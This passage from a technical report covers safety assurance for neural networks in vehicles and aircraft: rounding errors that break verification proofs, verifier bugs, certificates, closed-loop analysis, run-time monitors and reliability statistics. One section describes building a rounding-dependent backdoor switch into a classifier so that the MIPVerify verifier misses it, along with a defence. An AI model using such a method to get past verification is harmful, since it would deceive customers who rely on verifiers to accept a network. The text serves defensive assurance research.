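Above level D, the obstacles are again structural coverage and the verification of low-level requirements. The team was still evaluating several ways to compensate. They could measure which of the network's units the tests activate, although nobody has yet established what such a measure implies for each assurance level. They could also test whole taxiing scenarios chosen by statistical sampling, and monitor the units during operation for values outside the range seen in normal tests.

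The team also considers using several dissimilar components, so that each needs only level D where a single one would need level C. This depends on the components failing on different signs. If developers train them all on the same simulated airports, they may all miss a sign that looks different in the real world.

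## Does the proof hold for the deployed software?

The proof that the car stays on the road treats its network as a formula over exact real numbers. The car runs a program, and computers store most numbers only approximately. A 64-bit floating-point number has about 16 significant decimal digits, and the processor rounds after every operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of the operations:

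(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Suppose a car brakes when this sum exceeds 0.6. The exact sum is 0.6, so a proof over real numbers correctly shows that the car doesn't brake. But a program that adds from left to right brakes, because rounding makes its result slightly larger than 0.6.

A network computes many such sums, often with hundreds of terms each, and engineers rarely choose the order. A compiler may rearrange the additions or merge a multiplication with the addition that follows. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into parts that it adds in parallel. With some software the grouping varies from run to run, so even a frozen network may not give exactly the same output twice. Chips for embedded systems often use shorter number formats, such as bfloat16, which has only eight significant bits, so 256 + 1 gives 256.

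To save memory and time, engineers quantise a network by rounding each weight to a multiple of a fixed step and storing it as a whole number. If the step is 0.02, a weight of 0.517 is rounded to 0.52 and stored as 26. The quantised network is a different function, so a proof about the original doesn't cover it.

### Proofs that rounding broke

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that disprove a verifier's results on real computers. They trained one small classifier on handwritten digits and another on CIFAR-10. The verifier was MIPVerify, a complete tool that uses the mixed-integer encoding described earlier. From each data set they took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust and dimmed each until the proof only just succeeded. They searched within the proved region for an image that the running network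 would classify differently.

They repeated the search for five ways of computing the network's convolutions (layers that apply a small filter across the image), two on an ordinary processor and three on a GPU. All five are part of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. In 82 of the 320 cases, the search found a counterexample to a property that MIPVerify had reported as proved. Counterexamples were most frequent for a GPU algorithm that rearranges the arithmetic to save time, with 32 in 64 cases, compared with 50 in 256 for the other four methods combined.

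These figures don't measure how often an ordinary proof fails, because Jia and Rinard deliberately moved each image to the edge of what the verifier could prove. But engineers can reach the same edge by accident if they increase δ until the proof fails and then cite the largest value that worked. Their result then has almost no room for rounding error.

Looser methods happen to leave some margin for error. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard could still make it give a wrong result, but only by designing the network themselves.

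A network can also be designed to make the rounding error much larger. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) give the example of 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding from left to right gives 0, because the 2020 is lost when the processor rounds the first result. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 2020 gives 2020. The team built a small network whose classification depends on an error of this kind and tested MIPVerify on thousands of variants. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time with each of three solvers.

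The team then hid such a switch in a digit classifier. A slight change to one pixel turns the switch on, and the network outputs the wrong digit. All of the test images were therefore vulnerable to small changes, but MIPVerify reported that only 4.38% were, the same figure as for the original network.

This is unlikely to happen by accident, since trained networks normally tolerate small changes to their weights. The danger is sabotage, for example by a supplier whose customer relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept the network. As a simple defence, Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value. This left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11%. In about half of cases, the noise permanently disables the switch. Otherwise the switch still works but no longer depends on rounding, so the verifier can find it. In one such case, MIPVerify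 exposed the switch on 98.3% of the test images. The approval then has to apply to the altered network. The team also expects that other numerical attacks are possible.

### Careful rounding in the wrong order

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact answer always lies between them. This makes it sound for the formula, but not necessarily for the program, which does its own rounding. For example, 64-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent only even integers above 2⁵³, so a program that adds 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 from left to right under default rounding gets 2⁵³ instead of 2⁵³ + 2.

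| Order of addition | Program's result | Verifier's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

A verifier that adds the numbers in the second order proves that the sum is greater than 2⁵³, which is true of the exact sum. But a program that adds them in the first order returns 2⁵³. An attacker can use such a difference to build a classifier that behaves as proved on one computer and swaps its labels on another.

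Continental (2026), a supplier to carmakers, presents the same three values in slides on this research. It describes two new verifiers that account for the order of operations, and claims that only this approach can bound the errors behind such backdoors. In February 2026 it was still preparing the work for publication, so the claim is the developers' own assessment.

### How much error a proof can absorb

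Many properties can hold even if the program doesn't match the formula exactly. The car's controller must keep c + 2x − p between −1.25 and 1.25. If the network computes c = p − 2x, the expression is 0, and the software can get c wrong by more than a metre per time step without violating the property. The absolute-value network has no margin, because its output must be at most 1 and is exactly 1 at x = 1. Quantising a single weight from 1 to 1.01 therefore breaks the property.

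This suggests a way to extend a proof to the program. Let N be the verified network, P the program and E a bound on the difference between their outputs anywhere in the input set X. If the required limit is L, engineers can prove the stricter property

N(x) ≤ L − E,

and it follows that P(x) ≤ L.

Finding E is the difficult part. Comparing N and P on test inputs gives only the largest difference observed, and other inputs may produce a larger one. Jia and Rinard reject the informal approach of proving robustness for a δ of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. Nobody has shown that this reduction is large enough, and a network can amplify a tiny rounding error. A calculated bound would depend on details such as the order of additions and the number format, so Jia and Rinard ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.

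Another option is to remove the rounding. If the deployed network uses whole numbers throughout, and no value gets too large for its storage, every order of addition gives the same sum. Engineers can then quantise the network before verifying it, so that they verify the version that will run. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach, although they noted in 2020 that there had been much less research on training and verifying quantised networks than ordinary ones.

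### When the verifier has a bug

Verifiers are large programs, and a programming error can make one unsound even if its algorithm is correct. Developers have trouble noticing such errors on hard problems because nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported a proof for every property in a vision transformer benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that those results were later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. This is one more reason to doubt ACT's perfect score on vision transformers in 2026.

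Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark of false properties. They picked a point inside each input region and trained the network to misclassify it, while also training the network to resist the attacks that verifiers use to look for counterexamples. They then discarded every case in which a stronger attack still found one. This left 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, which they mixed with ordinary cases so that developers couldn't assume every property was false. A tool that reports a proof of a property with a hidden counterexample must have a fault.

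The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, which are among the best-known verifiers. The proof about the car relied on an unchecked result from Marabou. The proof may still be correct, but a safety case would need a reason to trust Marabou's result.

The competition now includes a version of this benchmark. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns 100 logic puzzles into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their complexity proof. Half of the puzzles are known to have a solution and the other half are known to have none. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one wrong result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools. Agate, an unfinished prototype, had 955 of these, NeuralSAT had 94, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. Some of these are missing counterexamples rather than false proofs.

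A clean record in the competition is weaker evidence than it seems, since a false proof can go unnoticed. The scoring can also reward guessing. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool that guesses "holds" gains points on average if it is right more than about 94% of the time.

Even a counterexample can be disputed. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated a constraint, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers reran each counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the input met the specification exactly but the output met it only to within 0.0001, the tool received its points, but the organisers didn't count the result against tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that their reference software also rounds, so the answer in the most borderline cases depends on the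 implementation.

### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verifier that reports only that a property holds gives users nothing to check. Proof-producing verifiers therefore also output a certificate, which records the proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it.

For the earlier proof that the absolute-value network's output is at most 1 when x is between −1 and 1, a certificate would list the two cases and a contradiction for each:

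- If x ≥ 0, then y = x. A counterexample needs y > 1, but x ≤ 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then y = −x. A counterexample needs y > 1, but −x ≤ 1.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possible x and that the inequalities in each case contradict each other. For larger networks, the certificate for a linear subproblem is a list of multipliers, one for each inequality. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results gives an impossible statement, such as 0 ≥ 1. The checker doesn't have to search for a proof and can use exact fractions, so a bug or rounding error in the verifier leads to a rejected certificate instead of a false result.

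Producing a certificate takes time and storage, because the verifier has to justify every final subproblem and intermediate bound it relied on. Each additional split makes the certificate longer. For networks with curved functions, the verifier must also justify the lines that enclose each curve. Zhou and colleagues add that existing proof production is tied to a specific verifier, so it can't be used to check the results of most other tools. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition.

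Even a checked certificate concerns only the formula that the verifier received, not the program or the original requirement.

### Qualifying tools and checking the final program

Under DO-178C, an aviation software standard, developers must qualify a software tool if they use it to skip or reduce a required activity and nobody checks its output. To qualify a tool, they write requirements and tests for it and show that it works correctly for its intended use. Qualification is generally stricter for a code generator, which can introduce a fault into the aircraft, than for a checking tool, which can only miss one.

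A neural network verifier would need qualification if its proofs replaced tests. It would be difficult to qualify a research tool that changes every year and depends on GPU libraries or a commercial solver. If the verifier produced certificates, developers could instead qualify only the small program that checks them.

Developers normally don't qualify compilers, because they test the compiled program. Testing is less reassuring for a network, since tests cover few of the possible inputs and a conversion error may affect only untested ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA wants developers to qualify the training software only if they claim certification credit for it. The agency prefers them to rely on it as little as possible and concentrate on the fixed model that will run in service. Developers also have to document every transformation between training and deployment, and show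 that none degrades the model's behaviour.

According to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the flight-software company Daedalean, it is a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold on the operational platform. The report's process includes a separate step to verify the deployed model's running time, memory use and accuracy. Developers following ED-324, a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, similarly check after integration that the implemented model is faithful to the trained one. Checking after integration matters because the final combination of compiler, libraries and chip doesn't exist earlier, and small errors that were acceptable at each conversion may add up.

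Engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This comparison can't provide the bound E, and it would miss a hidden switch like the one Zombori and colleagues built unless a test happened to activate it. But it can catch large mistakes if it starts from the original measurements. For example, the car whose software used an old scaling would pass if engineers fed the same scaled numbers to both networks, but the outputs would differ almost immediately if they started from distances in metres.

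## Can a proof about one network support a claim about the whole system?

Reluplex proved property 3 for every ACAS Xu network it checked. This property says that when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict". But when Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the motion of both aircraft, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, they found that an aircraft following the networks' advice can still hit the intruder. They found these collisions even though they assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately.

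Both results are correct. The proof covers a single run of a network, but the system runs a network every second. The advisory turns the aircraft, and the turn changes the distance and angles that form the next input, so the system is a closed loop. A network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" would satisfy property 3 every time, but the turns would cancel out and the aircraft would fly almost straight on.

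Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They first rounded the positions, headings and speeds to a grid, which left a finite list of possible inputs, so they could run the networks on each one instead of analysing their arithmetic. They then took every state in which the aircraft have no vertical separation and are less than 500 feet apart. For each, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, and kept only those earlier states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier states remain, the rounded system is safe. If a sequence of states leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, an ordinary encounter can end in a collision. Bak and Tran refined the grid until they found such sequences for the original networks too. With tighter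 limits on the speed of the system's own aircraft, they could prove the rounded system safe.

A closed loop can also make a system safer than its network alone, for example when a pedestrian detector detects someone it missed in the previous image.

### Contracts between components

The proof about the car on the windy road did cover a whole journey, because it combined a result about the network with one about the car's motion. Engineers describe such combinations with assume-guarantee contracts. A contract is a pair (A, G), which means that if assumption A is true, the component guarantees G. The contracts fit together if something in the argument supports every assumption:

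| Part of the argument | Assumption | Guarantee | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre | c + 2x − p is between −1.25 and 1.25 | Marabou's proof |
| Wind and sensor | none | the wind shifts by at most 1 per step, and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres | nothing beyond the assumption itself |
| Car's motion | both guarantees above | the car stays within 3 metres of the centre | proof in Agda |

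The system claim can fail if the sensor is less accurate than the proof assumes. Suppose dirt makes the sensor wrong by up to 0.75 metres. The car has been on the centre line for two time steps, but the earlier reading, p, was 0.75 and the current one, x, is −0.75. A network that computes c = p − 2x exactly returns a correction of 2.25. If the wind also shifts by 1, the car's next position is 3.25 metres from the centre, which is off the road, even though Marabou's proof and the Agda proof are both still valid.

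Only the sensor has violated its contract. The network still meets its guarantee, and the contract for the car's motion holds even though the car has left the road. A contract has the form "if assumption A holds, then guarantee G holds", which is true whenever A is false, so a component whose assumption fails meets its contract whatever it does. A safety case therefore needs separate evidence for each assumption about the surroundings.

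### Working out what the network must guarantee

For the car, the guarantee is a formula over two readings. Nobody can write such a formula for a camera image, but engineers can start from the rest of the system and work out which network outputs it can tolerate. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line, and a controller then steers left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

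The proof rule has two premises. The first is that the controller and aircraft stay within these limits as long as the estimates satisfy some assumption A. The second is that the camera and network always produce estimates that satisfy A. Together, the premises imply that the whole system stays within the limits.

The team built a simple model of the controller and aircraft, with three bands of position and three of heading, and left the network out. The limits held if every estimate was correct. An algorithm then allowed arbitrary estimates, traced back from each violation, and produced the weakest assumption that prevents all the violations. For example, if the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, the network may report a position on the right with a straight heading, or a central position with a heading to the right.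 Both estimates are wrong, but both make the controller turn left, which is the only safe command.

This requirement for perception is based on its consequences and is looser than a demand for accuracy. But the second premise is still unproven. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a proof infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather precisely. They suggest using the assumption to train and test the network, or to monitor it in operation.

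### Replacing the network with its error rates

Another option is to accept that the network makes mistakes and calculate how often they lead to an unsafe state. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this for TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They ran the network on 11,108 images and counted how often it confused one band of position or heading with another. The results for heading were:

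| True heading | Network reports straight | Network reports left | Network reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages, with a similar table for position, replace the camera and the network in the model, so a larger network doesn't make the model harder to analyze. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random using the percentages for the aircraft's true state, applies the controller's rule and moves the aircraft. This model is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one.

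The first two steps can be calculated by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The network often outputs a left heading instead, and the controller then usually turns the aircraft right. The chance of a right turn is about 27%, including the effect of errors in the position estimate. The aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right, and a second right turn, which has a 3.7% chance, would take it past the 35-degree limit. The model therefore gives a probability of 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%, that the aircraft exceeds the limit within two steps. This figure applies to the simplified model and not to real taxiing, because a real aircraft doesn't jump between three headings.

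PRISM, a program for analysing such models, does the calculation for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. The percentages come from a sample, so the team also calculated confidence intervals for the result, but within a two-hour limit they could do this for only four steps. The intervals also don't cover a change in the kind of image the camera takes, because the analysis assumes that the 11,108 images are representative and that conditions stay the same.

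The team also added a check to the model. If certain units inside the network have values associated with large errors, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. In the published results, the check lowers the probability of leaving the safe limits, and the probability of aborting is very small.

### Errors that occur together

The Markov chain makes a further assumption: once the aircraft's true state is known, an error at one step doesn't make an error at the next more likely. Such an assumption can change a result by many orders of magnitude. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of images, and the car hits them only if it misses them in ten images in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability for a given run of ten images is

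0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

If they are fully correlated, a detector that misses the first image misses the other nine too, and the probability is 1%. Between these extremes, let q be the probability of a miss immediately after another miss. The probability of ten misses is then 0.01 × q⁹:

| Chance of a miss after a miss (q) | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50% | 0.002% |
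| 90% | 0.4% |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 1% |

A test on shuffled single images can't distinguish between these cases, because the detector misses 1% of images in all four. Consecutive camera images show the same person in the same clothes and light, so the detector's errors are unlikely to be independent. SMIRK's requirement on five-image sequences was sensible because it measured runs of errors directly.

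TaxiNet's check has the same problem. About 17.9% of the images fail it, and the model treats each image as independent, so the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if low sun caused the first failure, it will probably affect the next nine images too, so the true probability could be much higher.

Later work on TaxiNet shows how much one shared cause can matter. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the images into bright and dark. The network estimated the heading band correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. The team built a separate Markov chain for each group and calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line in two stretches of 20 steps, given at least a 90% probability that it starts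 centred and straight.

| Light | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Both mixed at every step | 30.7% |

The last row imitates the earlier method, in which all images share one table of error rates. This amounts to choosing the lighting at random at every step, as if it could be dusk in one image and not in the next. The result is about ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one. Using a separate table for each lighting condition corrects this, but within each table Watson and colleagues still treat successive errors as independent once the aircraft's state is known. A wet surface or a faded centre line could also cause runs of errors, and the analysis covers only the conditions that someone thought to separate.

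### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that builds a system-level argument from contracts. The user can prove a contract in the proof assistant Lean, test it in simulation, or assume it with a stated probability. The tool then calculates a lower bound on the probability that the system meets its top-level contract, and prints the argument as an assurance case that lists the source of each result.

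If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

Two contracts at 99% therefore give 98%. This rule assumes the worst case, in which the two failures never coincide, so it holds however the failures are correlated. Correlation is a danger when an argument multiplies small failure probabilities, as the ten-image example does. ScenicProver multiplies the confidence levels of separate pieces of evidence. This requires all evidence to be obtained independently, which Vin and colleagues state as an assumption.

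One example is a car that must brake before it gets too close to the vehicle in front. It has three distance sensors. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the vehicle in front is wide enough, and the laser's is guaranteed if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The car uses the median, or middle value, of the three readings. If the radar and laser are both accurate to within the required error, the median must be too, whatever the camera's reading. In these conditions, a proof can therefore replace tests, and nobody has to verify the camera's neural network.

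The guaranteed conditions make up 35% of the cases, so the team could spend its whole simulation budget on the other 65%. If tests showed that the distance is accurate in at least 90% of those, for example, the combined figure for perception would be 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.9 = 93.5%. If the radar guarantee turned out to be false, the proof for the 35% would no longer apply, and no tests would cover those cases, so only the 58.5% from the tested cases would still have support.

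After eight hours of simulation, ScenicProver showed that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% for testing the system as a whole, both with 99.8% confidence. The combined argument assumes that full braking slows the car as specified in 99% of cases, which alone lowers the bound by one percentage point. In a second example, a drone flies along a wall in the wind. Proofs and sensor guarantees cover 53% of the cases, and the bound is 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing alone. Writing the Lean proofs for the car by hand took the team significant time. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote those for the drone in a few minutes, and Lean checked them.

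These examples demonstrate the method but are poor evidence about perception. The car's simulated camera returns the true distance plus a little random noise, without using a neural network, and the noise is the same in snow. The simulated radar reads too high when it fails and the laser reads too low, so if both fail, the median is the camera's reading, which is still good. In real snow, the laser and the camera could both be wrong, and the median could then be wrong even if the radar is accurate. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

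### A backup controller

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend run-time assurance, an architecture that doesn't rely on a proof about the network. A learned controller normally operates the system, but if the system gets close to an unsafe state, a monitor hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. This arrangement of two controllers and a switch is known as the Simplex architecture.

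The monitor has to intervene while the backup can still prevent harm. Suppose a learned controller drives a car at up to 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

If the monitor checks the distance ten times per second, the car can travel another 2 metres before the next check. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 1 metre, the monitor must switch when the measured distance is 28 metres or less. The car then stops in time whatever the learned controller did before the switch.

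The proof of this claim depends on the sensor, the monitor, the switch, the brakes and the road, so the learned controller doesn't need to be verified. The road matters because the car needs 50 metres to stop if ice halves its deceleration. The learned controller still has to be good enough that the backup rarely intervenes, but this matters more for usefulness than for safety.

A monitor can't guard against a network's errors if it gets its distance measurements from that network. If a pedestrian detector misses somebody, a monitor that uses its output calculates that the road is clear. ScenicProver's braking example includes a Lean proof that the car brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short, but the proof doesn't ensure safety if the measurement is wrong. *Science of Safe AI* notes that run-time monitoring is limited by the lack of ground truth, since nobody labels the images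 while the car is driving.

Checks on the network's internal values only partly solve this. TaxiNet assigned 3,333 of the 11,108 images to the wrong heading band, and 2,190 of these passed the check described above. Some may be small errors near the edge of a band, but a monitor that lets through two-thirds of the misclassified images can't replace evidence about the network.

The monitor that Păsăreanu and colleagues derived from the weakest assumption avoids the problem. It receives only the network's estimates, yet in the model it keeps the aircraft within its limits even when those estimates are wrong. Each estimate determines a command, and each command moves the modelled aircraft in a known way, so the monitor can calculate the true position from a known starting point. In the simplest version, it has seven states, one for each safe combination of position and heading the aircraft can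 reach. The guarantee depends on the model of the aircraft's motion, so a skid or a gust of wind could invalidate the guarantee.

The monitor also intervenes often. For both a more accurate and a less accurate version of TaxiNet, the probability that it detects a violation approaches 1 as the journey gets longer. The system then needs something safe to do. An aircraft on a quiet taxiway can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, and stopping on an active runway may be more dangerous than continuing. In collision avoidance, the backup would have to choose a turn, which is the same problem the network was supposed to solve. Engineers might not need the network if they could verify a simple controller that always chose well enough. Without such a controller, the safety claim still depends on the network's decisions.

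*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, assesses run-time assurance and contingency management (planning what the aircraft does when a function fails) as ways to reduce the risk of learned components in aircraft. It recommends further research on real-time monitoring and new AI-specific standards.

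## How much confidence can an assurance case justify?

Proofs, tests and monitors reduce doubt about a safety claim but don't remove it, so somebody has to decide whether the remaining doubt is small enough. For the most dangerous failures, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives the usual requirement as a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours.

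The most direct way to show that a system meets such a target is to run it and count the failures. If a system fails at a constant average rate of p per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

e^(−pt).

If the true rate is p or higher, a failure-free run of t hours has at most this probability. Engineers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below p must therefore keep going until the probability has dropped to 5%:

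e^(−pt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below p per hour takes about 3/p hours of testing without a failure. For a rate of one failure per thousand hours, that is 3,000 hours, or about four months. For one failure per billion hours, it is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, and running 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 34 years. A single failure during testing raises the total to about 4.7/p hours.

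The same rule applies to systems that act on separate occasions, or "demands". SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system, passed all eight of its system tests with the construction worker. Even if those tests were a random sample of encounters, they would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails in fewer than 31% of encounters.

Butler and Finelli of NASA examined several ways to shorten the test and found that none shortens it enough. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they cite, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of these would take 340,000 years.

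Another approach is to run several independently written versions of a program and let them vote, so that engineers can multiply the versions' small failure probabilities. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers would therefore have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single very reliable program.

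The exception is a system that receives inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input per day needs about 1.3 years of testing to show that it meets a given target, while a system that receives ten inputs per second needs more than a million years. Flight controls and cameras receive inputs too often to qualify for the exception.

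Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without a failure is only about one half. A clean record therefore supports predictions about a period of similar length, but not one a thousand times longer.

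All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use, that the system doesn't change, and that somebody notices every failure. A runway detector that has flown 3,000 hours in summer has no record of how it performs in snow. The calculations also treat demands as independent, but consecutive camera images aren't. A thousand images of one pedestrian are closer to one demand than to a thousand, so a developer should count encounters rather than images.

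### Counting a proof as prior evidence

The 3/p rule uses only a system's test record, whereas Bayesian inference can also include what else engineers know about the system. The assessor chooses a prior, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate was before testing, and updates it with the test results using Bayes' rule. However, nobody has a justified opinion about every possible failure rate, and a prior chosen for convenience can make the answer dangerously optimistic.

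Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000". The method then calculates the result for the worst prior that fits this statement. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) builds a safety case around this method for networks with fixed weights. Verification and other development work supply the initial confidence, and failure-free operation increases it.

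Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the probability of failure per demand is at most ε, and the requirement is a less strict limit p. The worst prior puts all of θ at exactly ε, because a system that good but no better is the least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where an unacceptable system has the best chance of passing the tests. After n failure-free demands, the confidence that the system meets the requirement is then at least

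θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For ε = 1/10,000 and p = 1/1,000, the number of tests depends heavily on θ:

| Prior confidence (θ) | Failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| No prior (3/p rule) | 2,995 |

With θ at 50%, the method requires more tests than the ordinary rule because it assumes the worst case for everything the assessor did not specify. With θ at 90%, the prior reduces the testing by more than two-thirds. The two 95% figures also differ slightly in meaning, since the ordinary rule limits how often a bad system would pass, while the Bayesian figure is a degree of belief.

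Prior confidence reduces the amount of failure-free operation needed, but not by enough for aviation's strictest target, a failure rate of at most one in a billion per hour. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the rate is at most one in ten billion per hour would still need about 830 million failure-free hours, or 95,000 years, to become 95% confident that the system meets the target. Almost all of the confidence therefore has to come from the prior.

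Zhao and colleagues show how a robustness proof could supply ε and θ. They imagine a network with one input, so that all possible inputs lie on a line. A verifier proves that the network's decision stays the same within a short interval around each labelled example. If the intervals cover 90% of the line and every input is equally likely in service, the network can be wrong on at most the other 10%, so ε is 0.1. The confidence θ is the assessor's belief that this reasoning is sound.

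Confidence in an assurance case depends on several assumptions. The verifier must have no bug that affects the result, which is a real concern given the false proofs described earlier. The label of each example must be right, and that label must also be right for every other input in its interval. The assessor must know how likely each input is in service, and the installed program must behave like the verified network. Zhao and colleagues call it an open challenge to turn such doubts into a justified value of θ. They suggest using expert judgement and statistics on the reliability of verification tools, although these statistics will overstate reliability as long as false proofs can go unnoticed.

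The larger obstacle is ε. If each input ranges from 0 to 1, an interval of width 0.1 covers a tenth of the possible values of one input, but a cube of the same width covers only one ten-billionth of the space of ten inputs. An image has thousands of inputs, so new camera images almost never fall inside a verified region. For image networks, ε is therefore close to 1, and the proof adds almost nothing to the prior. The method looks more promising for networks like the ACAS Xu prototype, where a verifier can cover whole ranges of distance and speed.

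For conventional software, some researchers use an even stronger prior, a stated confidence that the program is perfect and will never fail. Zhao and colleagues consider an equivalent for networks, but note that some error remains even after perfect training if competent people would label the same image differently, because no network can agree with all of them.

The framework also assumes that successive demands are independent and that neither the system nor its use changes. Zhao and colleagues cite work on relaxing these assumptions. They had not yet applied the framework to a real system.

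### Can the whole argument have a number?

Confidence in an argument is different from the failure rate claimed for the system. It also depends on whether the hazard list is complete, the specification is right and the tests were run properly. Researchers have proposed many ways to combine these judgements into one number for the top claim.

Most methods for quantifying confidence in an assurance case use Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose nodes are uncertain statements and whose arrows show which statements depend on which. The analyst supplies probabilities for the evidence and a rule for each step of the argument, and a program calculates the remaining probabilities. Dempster–Shafer theory divides an assessor's opinion of a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Unlike a single probability of 50%, these three numbers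 can distinguish an assessor who has not read a proof (0, 0 and 1) from one who has seen equally strong evidence on both sides (0.5, 0.5 and 0).

Such a number can change during operation. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose a Bayesian network for the object detector of a self-parking car. The network combines doubts about the data, model and tests with current measurements of conditions such as fog, rain and light to produce a confidence score while the car drives.

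In a 2016 study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed them slightly to see whether the results still made sense. They found counterexamples for nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce and one had an unsuitable example.

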